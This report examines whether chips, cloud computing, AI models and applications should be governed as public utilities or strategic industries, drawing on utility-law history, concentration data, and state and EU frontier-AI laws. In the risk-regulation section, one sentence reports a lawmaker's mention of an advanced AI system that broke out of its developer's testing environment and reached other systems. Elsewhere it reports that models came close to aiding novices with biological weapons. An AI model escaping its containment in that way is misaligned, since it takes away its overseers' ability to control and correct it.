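# Governing Private AI Infrastructure as a Public Utility or Strategic Industry

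## What are public-utility and strategic-industry regulation?

Public-utility regulation is a set of legal duties that governments place on private companies providing essential services, such as rail, electricity and telephone service. A utility may have to serve every customer in its area, treat them alike, charge prices that a public commission approves, or stay out of certain other businesses. Strategic-industry regulation is the set of controls that a state places on private firms it depends on for its security, chiefly arms makers. Under both, the company keeps its shareholders and profits, but the government has a say in decisions that an ordinary business makes alone.

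A few private companies hold most of the compute (the specialised chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models) and make the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time. This concentration of ownership has led people to ask whether either kind of regulation suits AI. American policy has mostly left that ownership alone. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government regulates frontier AI through laws meant for other industries and purposes, and that it never dealt with the problems of the cloud, search and app-store markets on which AI now depends.

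### The four layers of the AI stack

Investors and lawyers often picture the AI industry as a stack of four layers: applications, models, cloud computing and chips. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) follows a single request, for a joke about AI, down through the stack. The user types the request into ChatGPT, an application, which sends it to a model. In 2024 that model was GPT-4, which ran in the data centres of Microsoft's Azure, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power). Azure's machines needed chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, but a chatbot query still passes through the same four layers.

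Narechania and Sitaraman divide the model layer into data, the models that developers train on the data, and the means of reaching those models. The two main means of access give customers different degrees of control. From a model hub, a software developer can often download a model along with its internal settings, alter it and run it independently. With an application programming interface, or API, the developer's software sends each request to a model that stays with its owner, who can raise the price or close the connection at any time. Some companies own everything from the data to the finished application, while others sell a single piece.

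### How private businesses became utilities

Modern American utility law grew out of a dispute over grain storage. In the early 1870s, Midwestern farmers in a movement called the Grange objected to what railroads charged to haul crops and what grain elevator owners charged to store them. Illinois responded with a law that capped storage charges. Munn, who owned an elevator in Chicago, argued that the cap took property without due process of law. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Munn v. State of Illinois* how the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1877 by seven votes to two.

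Chief Justice Waite relied on a seventeenth-century English treatise on ports for the principle that property stops being purely private once its owner puts it to a use in which the public has an interest. The Chicago grain elevators stood between the railway tracks and the harbour, in what Waite called the "gateway of commerce", and were few enough to amount to a virtual monopoly. Justice Field, dissenting, objected that this principle had no limit. He argued that the public has a greater interest in houses than in grain stores, so by the same reasoning a legislature could fix every rent in the state. He would have allowed price control only where the government had granted the business a special privilege, such as an exclusive franchise.

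The majority's idea spread quickly. Ten years later, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created a commission to oversee the railroads. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, this made railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation. States set up commissions for gas and electricity in the early twentieth century, and in 1910 Congress put interstate telephone service under the railroad commission. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak, 2023) traces how lawyers turned the rules for particular trades into general duties, above all the duties to serve and not to discriminate between customers. By 1911, a treatise on the subject covered 5,000 cases in 1,500 pages.

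Utilities also received benefits in return. Macey and Richardson's *The Public Law of Public Utilities* quotes Massachusetts regulators who in 1927 listed these as permission to use the public highways, the power to take private land, and protection from unwise competition. Banking rests on a similar exchange. A bank needs a government charter before it can take deposits, and the law limits the other businesses it may enter. How far banking still works this way is disputed. In 2023, Ricks and Menand, two former Treasury advisers, called for reforms that would treat banks as public utilities, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

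For half a century after *Munn*, judges and legislators fought over who decided which businesses belonged in the category. As Macey and Richardson tell it, the Court first took back some of the power it had given up. In 1890 it held that judges could review whether a railroad's regulated rates were reasonable, and in 1898 it gave utilities a constitutional right to a reasonable return. After Kansas declared food, clothing and fuel to be public industries, the Court ruled in 1923 that a legislature could not make a business public simply by saying so, though Chief Justice Taft admitted that it was very hard to state a working rule for telling public businesses from private ones. The results were odd. Oklahoma could regulate cotton gins as a public service, but in 1932 the Court struck down its licensing of ice makers, partly because people could make ice at home.

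The dispute over which businesses could face price controls ended with *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). The Court accepted that the dairy trade was neither a monopoly nor a utility in the usual sense, but still upheld New York's control of milk prices. It wrote that "there is no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest", which left legislatures to decide which businesses to regulate. Congress would therefore not have to prove that a data centre is a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several) before putting it under utility rules. The Court did keep some protection for owners. Macey and Richardson note that the older utility industries can still challenge a regulated rate as confiscatory, meaning so low that it amounts to taking the investors' property.

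### What makes a business resemble a utility

If the courts no longer draw the line, someone else has to say which businesses should fall inside it. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, an October essay that distils a decade of research, holds that the test was never mechanical. Lawmakers reasoned by analogy and looked for a family resemblance to businesses already in the category. Three features recur:

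- The business supplies an input that many other activities need, as a railway does for farmers and factories.
- It sells a service rather than a good. A customer cannot trade a service on, which gives the provider a kind of power over those who need it.
- Something weakens competition. One or a few firms may be able to meet the whole demand efficiently, or the service may become more valuable as more people use it. Customers may find it too costly to switch, or the providers may have to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

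The layers of the AI stack fit this list to different degrees. Cloud computing fits well because it is a service that most AI developers need and cannot easily leave. Chips fit less well because they are goods that buyers can resell. A model resembles a utility service much more when developers use it through an API than when they download it. Applications also fit less well, since people mostly want them for their own sake and many companies compete to sell them.

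The looseness of the test is also its weakness. Field's dissent in *Munn* tried to show that the majority's reasoning was absurd by using the example of a blacksmith who shoes horses for the public, whom nobody would call a public official. Sitaraman lists horseshoeing blacksmiths among the trades that utility law covered. This could be evidence that the tradition is flexible, or that Field was right and the category excludes almost nothing. Requiring an important input does little to narrow the category, because steel and accountancy are important inputs too. The test therefore has to depend mostly on the third feature, weak competition, which is a factual question to settle separately for each layer.

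Utility rules have three groups of goals in Sitaraman's account. The first is industrial policy, which means getting infrastructure built across a whole territory, keeping it reliable and joining it into one system, sometimes by shielding it from ruinous competition. The second is preventing abuse by monopolists, the purpose people tend to associate with utility rules. Much of that abuse is of one business by another, as when a railway squeezes the firms whose goods it carries. The third is social, and includes universal access and keeping private wealth from dominating politics. This mix of goals helps explain why some writers call the whole field antimonopoly law while others see regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Both can find real examples. Giving a utility a protected territory, for instance, gets power lines built but also keeps rivals out.

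### The arms-maker tradition

Strategic-industry regulation addresses a different concern, that the state itself depends on the firm. A government can avoid this dependence by making its own weapons. For a long time the United States made much of its own weaponry, at factories such as the Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, which closed in 1968. Today it buys most of its arms from private contractors and controls those contractors in other ways.

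Strategic-industry controls cover security, output, ownership and exports. A company needs a government clearance for its premises and key staff before it can do classified work. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can issue priority orders, which a firm must fill before its other customers' orders. A federal committee reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and the president can block them. The government also uses export licensing to control which foreign buyers can get the product.

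Utility law and strategic-industry regulation serve different beneficiaries. Utility law gives rights to customers. For example, a farmer overcharged by a railroad could complain to a commission. Rules for arms makers serve the state, as buyer and as keeper of secrets, and give no one else a right to be served. The two traditions can impose opposite duties, since a utility must accept all eligible customers and an arms maker must turn some away. This complicates AI regulation because the same model may draft letters for a small business and sort intelligence reports.

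### One cloud provider under four approaches

Utility rules are a form of structural regulation, which governs who may own what in an industry, whom owners must serve, on what terms, and who decides. The two main alternatives in AI policy are innovation promotion, which mainly aims to speed up development, and risk regulation, which targets specified harms and does not try to change market structure.

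Suppose a cloud provider rents computing power to AI developers and also sells its own model. Chips are scarce, and one of its customers is a startup with a competing model. Real cloud companies are in a similar position. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk on AI policy, Ramzanali (2025) described Amazon, Microsoft and Google as expanding from the cloud into neighbouring layers of the AI industry, including through revenue-sharing deals and exclusivity agreements. Ramzanali added that cloud companies already favour the firms they have invested in over startups when they allocate resources.

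A structural regulator would look at the conflict of interest. It might forbid the company to own both businesses (structural separation), make it serve the startup on the same published terms as its own model team (equal access), or require that the startup be able to move to another cloud without rebuilding its product (interoperability).

A government that wanted to promote innovation would try to reduce the scarcity. It would speed up permits for new data centres, perhaps subsidise the centres, and remove rules that slow construction, hoping there would soon be enough chips for both. The provider would keep its model and its freedom to choose customers.

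Under risk regulation, officials would want to know what the model can do. They might require the provider to test it for dangerous abilities before release and report serious incidents afterwards, and they would require the same of the startup if its model were as capable. They would not be concerned with which of the two gets the chips first.

Officials who treated the provider as a strategic firm would ask it to protect its model from foreign spies, put urgent military work first, and accept a veto over who buys the company. The startup might end up worse off than before.

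Governments can use these approaches together, and most real proposals combine them. The approaches can still conflict, as when a priority order for the military displaces a customer with a right to equal treatment. Structural regulation also overlaps with antitrust law, which polices monopoly and unfair competition in every industry. Novak shows that the two grew out of the same political movement. In practice they differ mainly in timing, because antitrust enforcers usually act after a company has done something wrong, whereas utility rules set its duties beforehand. Narechania and Sitaraman expect utility rules to work better in AI. They reject the objection that the technology moves too fast for such rules, arguing that models change quickly but the basic organisation of the supply chain has been fairly stable.

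### Four meanings of "AI as a utility"

People who want very different things now call AI a utility. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that intelligence would be a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). Altman was describing a way of billing, in which the seller would charge for tokens, the units AI companies use to measure use (IBTimes UK, *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*). Fortune (2026) reported that he hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". A company can sell by the meter, at any price, without owing anyone a duty of service or asking a commission to approve its rates.

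Other writers use "public utility" to mean a regulated monopoly. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* compares large models to electric infrastructure and calls for regulating them in the same way. The article opens with concerns about safety as well as jobs, citing AI companies' own reports of models that come close to helping novices make biological weapons. Price controls would not obviously reduce that risk, so whether utility regulation would help depends largely on which duties it imposes.

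A third meaning is the open platform, which any business can build on without fear of exclusion. The idea follows "net neutrality", the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A report by Ramzanali and Rajan, as summarised by Vanderbilt Law School, proposes that companies that sell API access to a model be forbidden to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to the Claude model after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. Such a rule could leave prices to the market, so long as similar customers got similar terms.

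Finally, some people use the phrase to mean a public service, more like a municipal waterworks than a private power company. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends publicly owned computing power, data and models as alternatives to private ones. The definition of "public AI" it uses also includes utility-style regulation of private industry, so even this meaning does not assume that the state would own everything.

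## Which parts of AI are concentrated enough to regulate as utilities?

A market can be concentrated, with a few firms holding most of it, because those firms started early, bought their rivals or make better products. It is a natural monopoly only if one firm can supply the whole market for less than several could. Breaking up a natural monopoly wastes money, so governments have traditionally left it in place and controlled its prices. In other concentrated markets, it may be enough to help customers switch and rivals enter.

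### What makes a monopoly natural

Economists define natural monopoly by a property of costs called subadditivity. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the condition for two firms, following the economist William Baumol:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

The inequality has to hold for every way of splitting Q among any number of firms. It can hold at one level of output and fail at a higher one. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste until demand exceeds the first one's capacity. A newcomer may then be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the original owner.

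AI models look at first like a textbook natural monopoly. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $10 billion, that running it costs $40 per unit of work, and that the model lasts a year. If customers want a billion units that year, one developer can supply them for $50 billion, made up of $10 billion for training and $40 billion for running the model. Two developers who each train a model spend $60 billion between them, however they divide the customers. The second developer adds $10 billion at any level of output, so costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market for less than two could.

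Customers may still prefer to have two firms. An unregulated monopolist might charge $75 a unit, while two rivals need only $60 to cover their costs. If competition brings the price down to $60, customers pay $15 billion less even though the industry spends $10 billion more. Most of their saving comes out of the monopolist's profit, so society as a whole gains less than customers do. A commission that knew the monopolist's true costs could fix the price at $50, saving customers another $10 a unit. This is the classical argument for a regulated monopoly.

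The regulated monopoly loses that cost advantage if rivalry makes developers improve faster. If competition cut running costs from $40 to $30 while the protected monopolist's stayed at $40, two firms would also cost $50 billion in total, because the 25 per cent saving would cover the second training run. In a market ten times as large, a saving of 2.5 per cent would be enough.

Goldstein and Salib rest much of their case on this ratio of training cost to market size. They put OpenAI's upfront cost for a leading model at about $1 billion, against perhaps $5 billion a year to run its models and more than $10 billion in revenue, and conclude that training costs are too small to keep rivals out. The comparison somewhat understates the fixed cost, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research and new training runs.

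If the two models in this example were interchangeable, each developer would undercut the other until the price approached $40. Neither would then recover its $10 billion, and one would eventually leave, ending the competition. Both developers can last only if customers see a difference between their models. Goldstein and Salib think customers do, since someone may like one model for writing code and another for mathematics, and pay for both.

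### Chip design and fabrication

The chip layer is the most concentrated of the four. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, according to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Narechania and Sitaraman found estimates for that year between 80 and 95 per cent. Only TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and Samsung could fabricate chips of similar size and power. Both need photolithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines for the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each.

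High fixed costs, long development times and the experience that manufacturers gain by producing chips all keep newcomers out. Software is another barrier, since programs written for one family of chips may need reworking for another. The 2023 shares may overstate Nvidia's position today. Goldstein and Salib cite Google's own AI chips as a challenge to Nvidia, along with efforts by AMD and Intel to enter the market, though they grant that Nvidia's profit margins remain high. Google is also a cloud provider and a model developer, so its entry makes chip design more competitive but also puts three layers of the industry in one company.

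### Cloud computing

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share and so gives large firms extra weight. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

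| Provider | Share (%) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 1,358 |

Smaller firms share the remaining tenth of the cloud market and would add fewer than ten points to its Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing, at about 1,360, is below that threshold. Nvidia's 90 per cent share alone would produce an index of 8,100.

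Cloud concentration has also fallen slightly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the three leaders' combined share rising from 61 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2025. It has since returned to 61, as Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. Among the newcomers, Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

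The result depends on how one defines the market. A multinational company may need data centres on several continents and a full range of software, which perhaps only the three leaders can supply. If those three were the whole market, with the same relative sizes, the index would be about 3,500. The guidelines are also meant for judging mergers, and a merger between Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 608 points and take the index past 1,800. But the index does not measure how hard it is for an existing customer to leave its provider.

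In other industries, market share is a poor guide to how closely the government regulates. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) compares the top three cloud providers' share of the market (two-thirds, on slightly older figures) with the top three firms' shares in three US industries: fixed broadband (68 per cent), passenger airlines (63 per cent) and commercial banking (35 per cent). Banking is the least concentrated of these but among the most closely regulated, while Congress ended federal control of airline fares in 1978.

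The better argument for regulating the cloud is that customers have trouble leaving a provider once they have chosen one. Ramzanali describes private discounts for customers who commit to future spending, free credits that draw in startups, and bundles that combine cloud services with a provider's other products. Large datasets also take time to move, and providers have charged fees to move data out. European and British regulators have investigated the same problems. AI makes dependence on the cloud more serious because training a large model requires a great deal of computing power. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) still call compute the industry's most significant bottleneck, two years after their first assessment.

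### Models

Before ChatGPT's release, Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are very strong. A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it.

The argument has a supply side and a demand side. On the supply side, training is expensive and answering each query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as use grows. On the demand side, the first application in a market collects data from real customers before anyone else can. The data improve the product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. Narechania concluded that public oversight of rates and service would usually work better than competition in such markets, and could also limit intrusive data collection and discrimination.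 But Narechania conceded that software costs little to develop compared with building a power plant and a grid, so two competing software firms waste less than two competing electricity networks.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) similarly expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. The Brookings version adds economies of scope, meaning one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can.

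Since then the market has moved the other way. *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 by October 2024. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically keeps that position for only a few months. Goldstein and Salib add that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model. Startups overtook Google even though it had seemed the obvious monopolist in 2017, when it had the money, the data centres and the newly invented design behind today's language models.

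The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices also fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. That is far more than the 25 per cent fall that would pay for a second developer in the worked example, although better chips and algorithms would have lowered prices somewhat under a monopolist too. The OECD warns, however, that AI agents use many more tokens per task, so a customer's cost per task can rise even as the price per token falls.

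A change in training methods has weakened the demand-side argument. As Goldstein and Salib explain, developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Progress now depends more on designing good problems and simulated workplaces than on collecting users' conversations. They allow that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades by guiding people through real jobs.

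The monopoly theory is hardest to reconcile with how quickly open-weight models catch up to closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and many companies can sell access to the same one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long these models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. A closed developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for work that no open model can yet do, and that work keeps changing.

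The three-month gap is a rough average, and some customers face a longer one. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which is the relevant figure for a bank or government agency that will not use Chinese models. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Benchmarks also don't measure whether businesses switch. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work. They consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and write that competition for customers now extends beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

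The 2022 theory has been a poor forecast so far, but it could still come true. The OECD calls the model market highly oligopolistic despite the turnover, and lists self-improving AI among the features that could make a lead last. If a developer keeps its best model from competitors and can use it to build the next one faster, a three-month lead might grow.

Narechania and Sitaraman's later argument, that the supply chain is stable enough to regulate, holds up better. It doesn't depend on the same company having the best model every year. The four layers remain, and the three largest cloud providers are the same as when they wrote. Open-weight models do not change this much, because someone still has to rent or own the machines that run them. But the assignment of firms to layers has become less stable. Anthropic appears in a ranking of cloud providers, so a law that gives different duties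 to "cloud companies" and "model developers" needs to define both carefully.

### Investments and contracts between the layers

The shares above cover each layer separately, but the same companies are involved in several layers. The pattern began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an online history of AI. Anthropic chose Google as a cloud provider in February 2023. In July 2024 competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain jointly warned that such partnerships could steer the outcome of competition. The investments have since become much larger. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia, according to a news report cited by Goldstein and Salib.

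Ramzanali objects that the parent companies of the big cloud providers are at once suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the firms that rent their machines. Goldstein and Salib are less worried. They argue that new ventures need capital and that successful older companies hold much of it. They add that no technology giant owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have quarrelled as often as they have cooperated. That is a fair answer to the charge that the investors control the developers, but a weaker answer to the charge of favouritism, since a supplier with a stake in one customer has a reason to serve that customer first even if it doesn't control it.

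Long contracts for computing power also link the layers. These contracts can help competition by giving data-centre builders the assured income they need to borrow and build. But they can also reserve scarce chips years ahead, leaving startups with whatever remains. Which effect is larger depends on how fast suppliers can add capacity.

Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of later work by Korinek and Vipra, predicts a growing incentive to combine model development with chips, data and consumer products. A market with eight good model developers could then be less competitive than it looks if most of them depended on the same three or four suppliers and investors.

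### A verdict for each layer

**Chips** are concentrated enough, but utility rules work badly for goods that buyers can resell. Fabrication is closer to a utility service, because TSMC makes other companies' designs and its customers compete for production capacity. An equal-access duty would make sense there, but an American commission would have trouble enforcing it because TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. Narechania and Sitaraman favour industrial policy for this layer, with subsidies and government purchasing that also encourage competition.

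**Cloud computing** is the best candidate, despite a concentration index below 1,800. The cost of switching providers and the providers' conflicts of interest justify rules that require equal access and make switching easier. There is much less reason to control prices or grant protected territories. Several large firms already serve the market, spending doubled in eight quarters, and new providers are still entering, none of which suggests that a single supplier would be cheapest.

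**Models** do not currently behave like a natural monopoly, and price regulation would be hard to justify while quality-adjusted prices are falling this fast. A narrower duty is easier to defend for developers that sell API access and also compete with their customers. Such a developer can harm a customer that has built its product around the model by cutting off its access, even in a market with eight good alternatives. Stronger rules would be easier to justify if open-weight models fell well behind or if the leading developers began to raise prices together.

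**Applications** as a group are not concentrated enough to regulate as utilities, although ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users. Most people can open a competing chatbot in a minute. The OECD's main concerns about applications are exclusive deals, default settings and bundling, which a company that already controls an operating system or office software can use to steer people to its own AI. Antitrust law can deal with those practices without making every chatbot a utility.

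## How do innovation promotion and risk regulation treat concentration?

American AI policy has mostly aimed to speed up development and reduce catastrophic risks, rather than to change who owns AI. The federal government promotes faster development, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks. Neither effort targets concentration, but both affect which companies can enter the market and how long the leaders stay ahead.

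### The case for building first

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 federal actions. Agencies were to shorten environmental reviews, open federal land to data centres and look for rules that hold AI back. An executive order issued the same day offered faster permits, and possibly loans, grants or tax incentives, to data-centre projects that commit at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.

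The economic case for this programme depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies often gain more from using a new technology widely and experimentally than from inventing it. Rules on use can discourage those experiments. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans or medical care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

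Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but half at one with $10 million. Legislators can also only write rules around the products they know, which are usually sold by established firms.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can and do regulate the use of AI, but that the development of more capable models resists traditional methods. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant by satellite, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds. Countries also have military reasons to break an agreement that their rivals may be breaking, and voters who want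 better cancer tests and higher crop yields will not support restraint for long. Koonin concludes that rules which slow only Western developers would let less accountable ones take the lead. The paper still recommends that American laboratories keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to examine in confidence.

This is a strong argument against a worldwide limit on AI capabilities, but it is weaker for the most advanced models. Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough for a determined developer, which is plausible for models some way behind the best. But training the best ones takes large numbers of advanced chips, whose supply depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The argument also has little force against utility rules, which govern the sale of computing power and model access. Sales leave contracts and invoices, and customers complain when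 a provider cuts them off, so a regulator could enforce an equal-access duty without having to detect secret training runs.

### What faster building does to ownership

Innovation promotion treats concentration mainly as a result of shortage. If chips and data centres are scarce, whoever allocates them has power over everyone else, and building more of them reduces that power.

Parts of the Action Plan would help smaller firms directly. The administration encouraged open-weight models. It also proposed a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, because startups and academics often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers. In Congress, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to help federal agencies prepare their datasets for training AI models, according to the committee's Republicans. Public data is useful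 to newcomers that cannot buy their own.

The support for construction could instead increase concentration. Few companies can commit $500 million to one project, and the executive order does not require those that do to rent out the capacity on equal terms. If Amazon builds the data centre, the shortage eases but Amazon's share may grow. The Action Plan also asked for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations and orders, to remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The commission is one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, so a broad reading of "unduly" would weaken the main existing check on market power.

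### Overriding the states

The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to use preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, to stop states from regulating AI. Their first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to the 2025 budget bill. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* reports that supporters cut the moratorium to five years before senators voted 99–1 to remove it. In December 2025 House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a uniform national standard.

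Supporters of preemption object to a "patchwork" of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, as S&P Global (2025) reported. Fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small companies if they covered every business that uses AI, as the Texas bill nearly did. The objection is weaker against the state laws on frontier models, which apply to a handful of developers and closely resemble one another.

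The wording of a preemption clause also determines whether states can experiment with structural regulation. The moratorium proposed in 2025 covered state laws regulating AI models and systems in general, so it would probably have blocked a state from requiring equal access to a model's API. A clause limited to safety reporting and audits would still allow states to require it.

### What the risk laws require

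Risk regulation can address dangerous models without first settling whether anyone has a monopoly, which matters because a competitive market can produce them too. Eight developers with similar products might each be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and each might skip a test to release first. Officials also know little about what happens inside these companies. In Representative Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached other systems. She wanted a law to keep such incidents from staying secret.

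California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, disclose serious incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, though they choose most of its content themselves.

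New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The Illinois law of July 2026 has a very similar scope, according to DLA Piper (2026), but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

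| Law | Main threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Compulsory outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
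| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

*New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026) lists the Illinois deadlines, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists the state's penalties. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest California fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million, or 3 per cent.

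None of these laws limits what a developer may own or requires it to serve anyone. The EU Act comes closest to making market position a trigger for regulation, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk partly for its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. But the duties that follow designation concern safety. The Act gives a European startup a right to information about the model it builds on but doesn't guarantee that it can keep using the model.

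### Regulating the developer instead of the model

All four laws use training compute to identify the models that matter, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think is a poor guide. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold.

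Training compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two states could reach different totals for the same model. Developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore use characteristics of the company to decide when regulation applies. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Its duties could then cover matters that no test of a single model would reveal, such as how it vets employees, guards its research secrets and uses unreleased models internally. The paper leaves the strictness of those duties open. The mildest law would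 require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would require operating licences and continuous inspections, as in nuclear regulation.

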